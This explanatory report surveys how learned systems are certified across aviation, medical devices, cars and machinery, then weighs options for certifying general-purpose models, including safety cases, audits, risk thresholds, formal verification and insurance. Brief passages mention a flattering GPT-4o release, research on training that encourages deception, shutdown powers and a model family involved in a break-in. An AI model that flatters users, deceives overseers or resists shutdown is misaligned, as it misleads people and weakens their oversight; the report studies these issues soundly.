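Nobody can trace the detailed design of a learned part directly to what the aircraft needs, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing the joint American and European standard for machine learning in aviation. People design conventional software so that other people can understand it, but training produces a network's detailed design. A report on the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, calls the problem a lack of "traceability of design intent".

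Engineers can still trace a requirement into the data. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, set out how in guidance from March 2024. Its main steps look like this for an imaginary camera system that finds the runway during an approach:

1. Engineers define the conditions in which the whole system will work, such as the distance from the runway, the weather and the time of day.
2. They translate these into conditions for the learned part and add those that matter only to a camera, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The permitted ranges may be narrower than for the whole system.
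3. They write requirements for the data. These cover where each picture came from, its resolution, the accuracy of its labels, protection against corruption, and whether the collection represents all the conditions in step 2.
4. They divide the pictures into three independent sets, one to train the model, one to choose between versions and one to test the result. If pictures of the same approach to Zurich appear in both the training and test sets, the model may score well just by recognising Zurich.
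5. They test the trained model against the original requirement and check how it responds to pictures outside the permitted conditions.

The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of conditions. If the engineers distinguish five distances, six sun angles, four kinds of weather and three runway surfaces, there are 360 combinations. By the rule of three, showing that the model misses fewer than one runway in 1,000 under each combination takes 3,000 pictures without a miss for each, or 1.08 million in total. Successive frames from one approach look much alike, so the real number would be higher. The engineers can use fewer pictures only if they can show that good results under some conditions predict good results under similar ones. EASA regards this as one of the main challenges.

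Tracing through data also works in only one direction. A reviewer can check whether the test set includes wet runways at dusk, but can't pick a weight in the network and find out what it is for. The network may have learned a behavior that no requirement called for and no test image triggers.

### Aircraft

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
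|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information with no link to decisions | Everything else |
| 1 | Provides information or suggests decisions | Decide and act |
| 2 | May choose and carry out actions | Oversee everything and can override it at any time |
| 3A | Has full authority to decide and act | Monitor from a distance |
| 3B | Has full authority to decide and act | Nothing during the operation |

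Level 0 comes from EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September.

Aviation engineers also give software a development assurance level, a separate scale based on how much harm a failure could do: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. In its 2024 guidance, EASA said that it would initially accept systems trained on labelled examples only up to level C, because there were not yet accepted methods for meeting some of the objectives at the highest levels. The limit was D for systems that learn from unlabelled data. Designers can normally give a part a lower level if another, independent part backs it up, but EASA ruled this out for learned parts until there is more experience with them.

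The draft joint standard also stops at level C, so makers can't use it if their hazard analysis calls for a higher level. It covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and whose weights stay fixed in service. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page still listed the standard as a draft in late October, with a target date of 31 December. An analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

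EASA's formal rules are also unfinished. The agency published its first proposal on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers learning from labelled and unlabelled data at Levels 1 and 2 and leaves generative AI, including language models, and reinforcement learning for later. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public consultation has closed, but as of September 2026 EASA had not published its responses or its planned second proposal, for particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and Level 3, but such guidance only explores what later rules might require.

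Language models may enter aviation earlier as engineering tools, for instance to draft test plans. EASA says such a tool may not need its own qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. Otherwise, it should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. When human review replaces qualification, the safety argument depends partly on the reviewers, who tend to miss rare errors. EASA similarly says that in operations, simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

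The FAA is less far along in writing rules. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that the agency's 2024 roadmap has no timetable, whereas EASA's forecasts fully autonomous airliners around 2050. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. Engineers can assure the safety of the first kind during design and validation, as they do for other equipment, but the second needs another method. The agency wants to gain experience with experimental aircraft and small drones before it considers passenger flights, according to Urban Air Mobility News.

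Both agencies treat a retrained model as a new version that needs new evidence. EASA wants strict version control, so that only tested and approved models enter service. It also wants monitoring for drift, which occurs when real conditions no longer match the training data. For example, a new airport terminal behind a runway could cause drift.

The FAA also funds research on the levels that the new standard leaves out. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, published in July 2026, sets out a safety argument for a neural network at level A. It relies on three "overarching properties" that researchers have proposed as an alternative to detailed checklists. The maker must show that the written description of the system captures what people need (intent), that the system does what the description says under foreseeable conditions (correctness),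 and that anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm (innocuity). Innocuity covers the behaviour that tracing through data can't find, and it is the hardest property to show for a network nobody can read. The study offers a way to organise such an argument, but certification would require much more. Another FAA report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), acknowledges that it is still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence.

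### Medical devices

Medical regulators have much more experience approving AI products. By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices on its public list, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

Most makers use a route called 510(k), in which they show that a device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. The 510(k) route is quick, but software that reads scans can often qualify with tests on stored images, which don't show whether patients will do better.

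The evidence was stronger for IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised through De Novo in 2018 to screen for diabetic eye disease. It was the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It detected 87.2% of the cases that needed a specialist and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other patients. The minimum targets, set in advance, were 85% and 82.5%. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, it would miss about 13 of them and refer about 84 of the others unnecessarily.

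An aircraft part that failed this often would never be certified. The FDA could accept this failure rate because the disease usually develops slowly, patients can repeat the test, and many people with diabetes otherwise skip their eye examinations. The trial tested the whole procedure, including staff at ordinary clinics taking the photographs, and the authorisation covers only that procedure.

### Changes approved in advance

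A medical device maker normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Makers of learned systems want to retrain them more often than that allows. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and the agency issued its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

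- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for making and testing each change, with the results it must achieve before release;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

Suppose the maker of a scan reader expects hospitals to buy a new brand of scanner. Its plan might allow it to retrain the device on images from that scanner. The new version would have to detect at least 90% of tumours in 2,000 test scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, and do no worse than before on the old scanners. If it passes, the maker can release it without another application. Otherwise, the old version stays in use. The maker can't use the plan to give the device a new purpose, such as detecting heart disease.

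The weak point is repeated testing, because an unsatisfactory version can pass by luck. If each such version has a 5% chance of passing and the maker tries 20 with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A sound protocol therefore requires a record of failures and either limits the number of attempts or requires fresh test data.

These plans don't work well for devices built on another company's language model. The device maker can promise to test each new version before using it, but it can't describe in advance what the supplier will change. It would need a contract requiring the supplier to keep the old version available until the tests are complete.

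The FDA told its advisers in November 2024 that it had not yet authorised any device that used generative AI. A year later it asked them how to evaluate generative AI devices for mental health, whose conversations can take any direction. The FDA decides whether to regulate a product based on its intended use, not on whether it contains a language model, so a general chatbot doesn't become a medical device just because people ask it about chest pain.

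Some software for doctors also falls outside the FDA's control. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a clinician's decision is not a device if it meets several conditions. For example, it may not analyse medical images, and the clinician must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently instead of relying mainly on them. This leaves the doctor to catch the software's errors, but Jabbour and colleagues found that showing clinicians what a biased model had relied on did not significantly help them.

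### Cars

Car engineers first had to work out what kind of safety problem a learned part creates. ISO 26262, their main functional safety standard, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily the driver could keep control. They then assign it one of four integrity levels, from A to D (the strictest), or no special requirement. At level D, the target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Hazards in driverless cars tend to receive higher ratings because there is no driver to regain control.

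A car can be dangerous even when nothing has malfunctioned, as in the Uber crash of 2018. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such dangers, which arise when the intended design is not good enough for the situation. Engineers sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They try to make the known hazardous ones safe and to find as many of the unknown ones as possible, though they can never confirm that none are left.

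ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. According to slides by Jama Software (2025), which sells requirements-management tools, engineers following it must trace each safety requirement to the safety goals, assumptions, driving scenarios and suspected causes of error behind it. They must provide evidence for the connection as well as a database link. They also specify the inputs for which the system's performance is limited, and revise the requirements as they learn more from testing.

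UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. It lists many topics the case must address, such as how the car recognises unusual road users, but sets no maximum crash rate or driving test. The maker chooses its own claims, and an independent assessor looks for gaps in the argument. The maker must also use measurements from the road to check whether its assumptions still hold.

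United States law does not require any of these standards. Carmakers there certify that their own new models meet the federal safety standards, then start selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys and tests some cars, investigates defects and can order recalls. The federal standards cover features such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none of them tests whether software can drive. A state may demand more, as California does with its permits for driverless cars. After a software update, the maker again decides whether the car still complies. Under this system, a fault may be corrected only after it appears on the road, as in Waymo's recalls after its cars hit a towed truck and passed stopped school buses.

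In Europe, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale, usually after an independent technical service has tested it. The authority applies UN Regulation No. 157 to systems that keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance without the driver's attention. The National Academies committee compares the regulation's standard scenarios to a driving test. In one set of scenarios, another car cuts in. Guidance in the regulation compares the system with a model of a competent driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, during which a car at 60 km/h travels about 19 metres. The system should avoid any collision that the modelled driver could have avoided.

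Another UN regulation, No. 156, requires a maker to have an approved process for managing software updates and to return to the authority if an update affects anything the approval covers. EU rules from 2022 extended approval to fully automated vehicles, initially for up to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. The authority checks the maker's safety management as well as the vehicle, because track tests cannot cover everything that happens in traffic.

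Neither the European nor the American system excludes any kind of AI by name. Both focus on how the vehicle behaves, so a maker could use a language model to plan a car's route through a junction. In Europe it would first have to convince an authority that the car was safe, while in America it would mainly have to judge the safety and legal risk itself and satisfy any state that requires a permit.

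### Machinery

From 20 January 2027, EU Regulation 2023/1230 will replace the 2006 directive on machinery, which covers products from woodworking saws to factory robots. Makers may assess most machines themselves. For six categories, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national government, even if they have followed every relevant standard. Two of the six are safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in.

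A camera that stops a press when it recognises a hand would be a safety component. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, assess the maker's entire quality system, or check every unit. The Regulation also prohibits machines of this kind from acting beyond their defined task and movement space, and it requires that people be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, which must remain available for a year. A log of each new version of the safety software must remain available for five years. Both records are kept solely to demonstrate that the machine meets the rules if a national authority makes a reasoned request.

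If someone changes a machine in a way the maker did not plan, and the change creates a new hazard or a greater risk that calls for further protection, that person takes on the maker's legal duties and must have the affected part assessed again. Changes that the maker foresaw in its original risk assessment don't trigger these requirements, which allows for something like the FDA's change plans.

The term "self-evolving" clearly covers a system that keeps learning in the factory. It may not cover a network whose weights never change after delivery, the only kind that aviation would accept, but a cautious manufacturer would assume that it does.

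The rule also encourages makers to use guards, because it makes this safer design cheaper to bring to market. Suppose a robot uses a neural network to decide how to pick up parts, while an ordinary light curtain cuts its power whenever a person comes near. The network performs no safety function, so it does not by itself trigger a compulsory outside assessment. If the maker removes the light curtain and relies on the network to recognise people, the assessment becomes compulsory.

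Current machinery standards lack requirements for AI in safety functions. The National Academies committee describes a draft ISO and IEC specification, TS 22440, that could eventually supply them for machinery, cars and process plants.

### Europe's AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies across sectors and imposes its heaviest safety duties on "high-risk" systems. The maker of such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documents and logs, give users adequate instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and security. The Act doesn't set numerical thresholds for what is suitable, because it covers uses as different as exam marking and border control.

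A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment, or if it serves one of the purposes on a list. The list includes sorting emergency patients and helping judges research and interpret the law, but not helping lawyers do so, although most of the known court fabrications came from that use. Makers assess their own systems for nearly all the listed purposes except biometrics, so the high-risk label does not mean that an independent body has certified the system.

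None of these duties applies yet. In June 2026 the EU postponed them through a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amid concerns that neither companies nor regulators were ready (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products (Mondaq, 2026, *EU AI Act News*). A system already in service by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives makers a reason to leave older systems unchanged, which helps keep test results valid but may also keep an inferior version in use.

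The delay is meant to allow time for harmonised standards, the technical documents that turn phrases such as "suitable accuracy" into procedures. A maker that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver them by April 2025. The first draft for public comment, on quality management, came out that October, and the full set was not in place when the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. Until the standards are in place, makers have to interpret the Act themselves and risk a regulator disagreeing.

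The AI Act applies its high-risk duties directly to medical devices, toys and radio equipment, within each sector's existing approval process. For cars, aircraft and trains, the legislators left the requirements to be added through each sector's own law, which is why EASA wrote its 2025 proposal. Machinery was originally in the first group, so makers of learned safety components faced both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus moved machinery to the second group, and the AI requirements are now to reach machine makers through the Machinery Regulation. That Regulation still applies from January 2027, so outside assessment of self-evolving safety components will begin well before most of the AI Act's high-risk duties.

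European law requires a new assessment after a substantial change to a high-risk system. If the system continues to learn in service, changes that the maker defined and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, which is much the same approach as the FDA's.

### Shared features and what is missing

All these regimes depend on a fixed use. An authority or maker can set a target for detecting eye disease in photographs from a clinic, or for avoiding a car that cuts in at 60 km/h, but not for "answering questions". They also rely on a fixed version, or on changes that somebody has agreed in advance, because test results say little about a version that nobody has tested. The third common feature is the duty to report accidents, though the deadlines differ widely:

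| Rules | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused | 30 days, or five working days if the danger calls for urgent action |
| US automated driving | The more serious crashes, such as those with a death or a trip to hospital | Five days |
| EU civil aviation | Events that may endanger an aircraft or people | 72 hours |
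| EU AI Act, once its high-risk duties apply | Serious incidents | 15 days; ten for a death; two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

People report harm only if they recognise that the AI contributed to it. A pilot will notice if a system points to the wrong runway, but a doctor may never connect a missed tumour with the software that failed to mark it. Most of these rules also don't require records of how often people use the product, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports.

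The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that governments have made real progress with guidance, but that guidance alone can't meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems. In its view, these systems need new standards, regulations and test methods, some shared across sectors and some specific to each, and the shared and specific rules must be compatible. Europe has repeatedly changed how the AI Act relates to its product laws, which suggests how difficult this is.

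The committee also wants an independent, publicly funded body in each field to receive reports of crashes and near misses in which a learned system misread its surroundings. The body would investigate the causes and publish its findings. The committee also calls for a process for forcing makers to correct every system already in use. Experts would keep changing the test scenarios to reflect recent failures, so that makers could not tune their products to a known test. Civil aviation has worked in a similar way for decades. Under the proposal, a hospital that found a dangerous error in a scan reader could report it to the body, and other hospitals with the same version would hear about it before they repeated the mistake.

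## What could certification of a general-purpose model look like?

Aviation, medical and car regulators all start from a product's stated use, but a general-purpose model has none, so nobody can certify it as simply "safe". Some proposals would wait until a customer chooses a use, then certify the model for that use. Others would certify something that stays the same across uses, such as what the model is unable to do, how its maker works, or who will pay for any damage it causes.

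### A safety case for one use

The last of the eight steps in conventional safety engineering is a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes facts, such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

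Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened and what to do next. A ward doctor reads and signs each letter. The hospital's top claim might be: "On these six wards, with this version of the model and these instructions, at most one letter in 1,000 goes out with an error that could seriously harm the patient." The table breaks this claim into parts, using invented figures.

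| Sub-claim | Evidence | Argument | Where a critic would attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff know which errors could do serious harm | A hazard analysis by ward doctors, pharmacists and family doctors; five years of complaints | People who write and receive these letters know how they go wrong | A model may make errors that people never make |
| The drug list is correct | Tests of a short program that copies the list from the pharmacy record | The model never writes this part | The pharmacy record may be out of date |
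| At most one draft in 100 has a serious error elsewhere | Doctors checked drafts for 1,000 randomly chosen past patients and found four | Four errors in 1,000 give a 95% upper limit of 0.92% | Future patients may differ |
| Signing doctors miss at most one serious error in ten | The hospital planted 300 errors, and doctors missed 20 | The 95% upper limit is 9.7% | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
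| The system stays the same | A contract with the supplier; a daily check of the version name | Test results apply only to the system that was tested | The hospital can't inspect the supplier's servers |

Multiplying the two upper limits gives 0.0092 × 0.097, or about 0.0009, just under the allowed rate of one letter in 1,000. Serious errors in the drug list could affect about one more letter in 9,000 before the total exceeded that rate. Each upper limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the hospital can be only about 90% confident in both. If doctors miss 30% of the model's real errors, which are subtler than the planted ones, the rate could be almost three times the allowed rate.

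The main advantage of a safety case over a list of test scores is that an outsider can see exactly which row to challenge. The hospital still has to justify an error rate of one in 1,000, probably by comparing it with the error rate in letters doctors write unaided. Lee and colleagues point out that the people or systems used as a baseline often have no formal certification, so the hospital would have to measure its doctors' error rate too.

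The case applies to only one use, and its last row depends on the supplier. This suggests what a model's maker could usefully certify, much as American ironworks once had to stamp the quality of their iron on boiler plates. The maker could promise to keep a version unchanged for a stated period and to give notice before replacing it. It could also publish how often that version adds unsupported statements when it summarises a document, and who could alter its training text. A hospital could use each of these as evidence in its own case.

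### Safety cases for the model itself

Frontier developers usually make a different main claim, that releasing a model will not lead to a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to argue for this. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even if it could cause one.

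An inability argument partly solves the problem of certifying a model that has no specified use, because a model that can't do something can't do it for any customer. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have written a template for such an argument about hacking. The developer identifies the attacks that would matter most, builds simpler tasks that anyone capable of those attacks could do, and tests whether the model fails them even with good tools and expert prompting. The argument no longer works once the model starts to succeed at these tasks. It also covers only harms that require unusual ability, so it can't rule out fabrications such as an invented drug dose.

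Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), researchers at the University of York, long a centre for safety engineering, think the developers use the method's name but leave out most of its substance. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they object that developers build their cases around the decision to release a finished model. In aerospace, they write, an engine is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm. Tests such as firing birds into it are one step among many. AI developers instead argue that a model is safe because they couldn't find anything wrong with it at the end.

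The York group thinks a proper case would begin before training. The developer might remove dangerous material from the training text, or consider whether a more efficient design would make the model's reasoning harder to read. The group also criticises details, including a claim in the AISI hacking template that rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

Developers have a reasonable answer to part of this. Lee and colleagues explain that engineers design an aircraft to a specification, but a developer discovers what a model can do only after training it. Nobody can write a full hazard analysis for abilities nobody has predicted, so much of the evidence has to come late. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at AISI have also started to look at earlier stages. They suggested a separate safety case for pretraining and asked how far current training encourages deception. Feakins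 and colleagues acknowledge this work but think separate cases would hide how decisions at one stage affect the next.

The two sides mostly disagree about emphasis, and the York group's point holds even if capabilities are unpredictable. The flattering version of GPT-4o passed its final tests. The fault came from a decision about rewards, which OpenAI would have had to justify if the safety case had started earlier.

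Safety cases can also fail in the industries that invented them. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its operators had a safety case, written over several years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people writing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has raised the same worry about AI. He has argued that writing a case for a conclusion harms people's judgment and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. An independent reviewer whose job is to find flaws helps counter this problem.

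### Auditing the company

California has written the most detailed rules on who may do such reviews. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. According to Mondaq, AB 1405 makes it illegal from January 2029 to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. Auditors may not have interests reasonably expected to impair their objectivity, and may not evaluate their own earlier work. They may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

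SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors that convince the state of their expertise in assessing AI risks. Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods for the state to judge. The state must publish its criteria by May 2027, a deadline the governor brought forward by order.

Neither law requires AI companies to hire an auditor. A company that does gets some help in court if it is sued, but the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators weakened this incentive as the bill progressed. The original bill would have made certification a defence to liability, so a person injured by a certified model could have lost on that ground alone. A later draft would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not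 conclusive of" the case, so a court may weigh it with the other evidence.

Legislators also removed the standards that auditors would have applied. In an earlier version of the bill, sponsored by the non-profit Fathom, a state commission would have written minimum standards and stricter "advanced safety standards", according to a California Assembly analysis. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the commission's removal but still called a state framework for IVOs premature.

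California defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A company can pass such an audit without having a safe model. Suppose a developer's plan is to give each new model 500 hacking tasks and delay its release if it solves more than 10%. An auditor confirms that staff ran the test correctly and that the model solved 8%. This shows that the company followed its plan, but not that the tasks resemble real attacks, that 10% is a sensible limit, or that 8% reflects the model's full ability.

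Checking the plan can still expose a company that skips its own tests to meet a launch date, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the weights. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) notes that few existing resources cover both how a company builds a system and what the system does. An audit must cover both to support a claim about safety.

Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the law with California's and New York's laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so the auditors will probably focus on whether developers follow their published frameworks.

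At the federal level, the only commitment is a voluntary White House accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. A company that ignores the accord breaks no law. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, criticised it in Fortune under the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it.

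California may go much further. In November 2026 the state published recommendations it drew up with four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the main ones. The state would set baseline standards, and independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and use. State officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the testers would give regulators their unredacted findings. All of this needs legislation. Wiblin, who supports the plan, reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that legislators return on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through.

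### Saying how hard the auditor looked

"Independently audited" can describe two days of interviews or a year with full access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

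An assurance level describes how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves, whereas a safety integrity level for industrial equipment limits how often a safety function may fail. A very thorough audit can show that a model is dangerous, so a buyer can't judge a model's safety from the assurance level alone. A useful certificate would therefore state both the claim and the level, for example "this version can't complete the listed attacks without human help, level 2".

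### Licensing below a stated risk

Some researchers want governments to set a maximum probability of catastrophe and license only models that stay below it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested a limit of around one in 100 million per year for human extinction, by analogy with the limits for nuclear plants. In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, urged AI companies to calculate the probability that they would lose control of a highly advanced system. He followed the example of the physicist Arthur Compton, who in the 1940s reportedly accepted the first atomic bomb test after estimating the odds that it would ignite the atmosphere at slightly under three in a million.

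Such a limit works for a model with no stated use because it covers the total risk from all uses. It would also force companies to disclose how much risk they impose on everyone else.

The difficulty is in showing that a model meets the limit. Compton could rely on known physics, but no comparable theory predicts what an AI system will do, and nobody can measure the rate of an event that has never happened. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg identified a further problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A risk estimate depends on an argument, and the argument may be wrong. The overall probability of a catastrophe is

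P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a company calculates a risk of one in 100 million, which just meets the limit. Reviewers think there is one chance in 1,000 that the calculation contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the real risk is one in 1,000. The possible flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and accounts for nearly all of the overall risk, which is about 100 times the limit. For a frontier model, one chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw would be a very generous assumption.

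Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend a more modest use of such limits in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would push a model above that level without better safeguards. It would base day-to-day decisions on tests for those abilities, which are easier than calculating the total risk. The probability of harm would help the company decide where to set limits on abilities, but a licence would not depend on proving it.

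### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want mathematical guarantees in place of estimates. Their framework has three parts:

- a safety specification, which defines in mathematical terms which outcomes are acceptable;
- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is accurate.

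For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, for example, the specification could be that the patient's blood sugar has less than a one-in-a-million chance of falling below 3 millimoles per litre on any given day. The world model would be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, with a range for each uncertain quantity. The verifier would check a proof covering every dose the controller could give and every value within those ranges.

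The advocates suggest using a powerful model to write a small controller and a proof that the controller is safe. A simple program can then check the proof, so people needn't trust the model that wrote it. The advocates do not expect to prove anything about the model's own billions of weights. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme on related ideas in 2024.

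The guarantee fails if the world model omits something relevant. A patient who starts taking steroids may respond to insulin in ways the equations don't allow for, and the proof, though correct, would not apply to that patient. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody is likely to have accurate enough models of the physical world for the most important threats. Supporters reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty and that AI may help people build better ones.

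The idea is promising for machines with well-understood surroundings, such as pumps and power equipment. It doesn't certify a general-purpose model, because each specification describes one task and the certificate would apply to the controller that the model wrote. Nobody knows how to write the specification for a model that gives legal advice.

### Insurance

An insurer doesn't certify that a product is safe, but it loses money if it misjudges the risk. That gives it a reason to inspect carefully, as the first boiler insurers did.

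Many insurers have so far responded to AI by limiting what they cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability cover. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 losses caused at once by one faulty AI agent.

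Insurers depend on losses being mostly independent. If 10,000 firms each have a separate 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim, an insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If all the firms use one model, and the 1% is the chance that a fault in it leads them all to claim in the same year, the average is the same, but in about one year out of a hundred the insurer owes $10 billion.

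Some specialists do sell insurance against poor performance by AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla began to offer policies from insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI tool does worse than expected, such as when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy would not pay for the errors of a chatbot that had always been wrong 5% of the time, so the customer still bears the cost of ordinary fabrication. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has written a standard for AI agents, and companies whose agents pass an audit against it can buy insurance.

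An insurance policy is therefore some evidence that someone with money at stake has examined a particular use. It is weaker evidence about disasters, because every policy has a maximum payment and the insurer has no financial reason to worry about damage above it. Nuclear insurance is limited in the same way. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, reactor operators buy the private insurance available and then share further costs up to a total of about $16 billion. Congress would decide on any compensation beyond that.

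### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The inspectors of 1838 depended on boat owners for their fees, and many AI auditors depend on developers. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares these auditors with the credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks packaged loans and paid the agencies to rate the packages. If one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant one. The agencies had government approval, as IVOs will, but it did not prevent this.

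Penalties have to be large to change this. Scholl mentions that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of $745,000. If one bad audit in 50 leads to a fine of that size, a lenient auditor can expect to lose about $15,000 per bad audit, far less than a major client pays. Scholl adds that people who buy a building want it to meet the fire code, but some buyers of AI may prefer a lightly audited product with more features, because much of the risk falls on others.

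AI evaluators already acknowledge some of this pressure. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The analysis also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, but an evaluator with less reputation to protect might have been more reluctant to do so.

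The AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and can't stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators. California's 12-month rule partly addresses recent employment. The state also bars an IVO from accepting a fee that depends on its findings, but a client unhappy with those findings can still hire a different one the next year.

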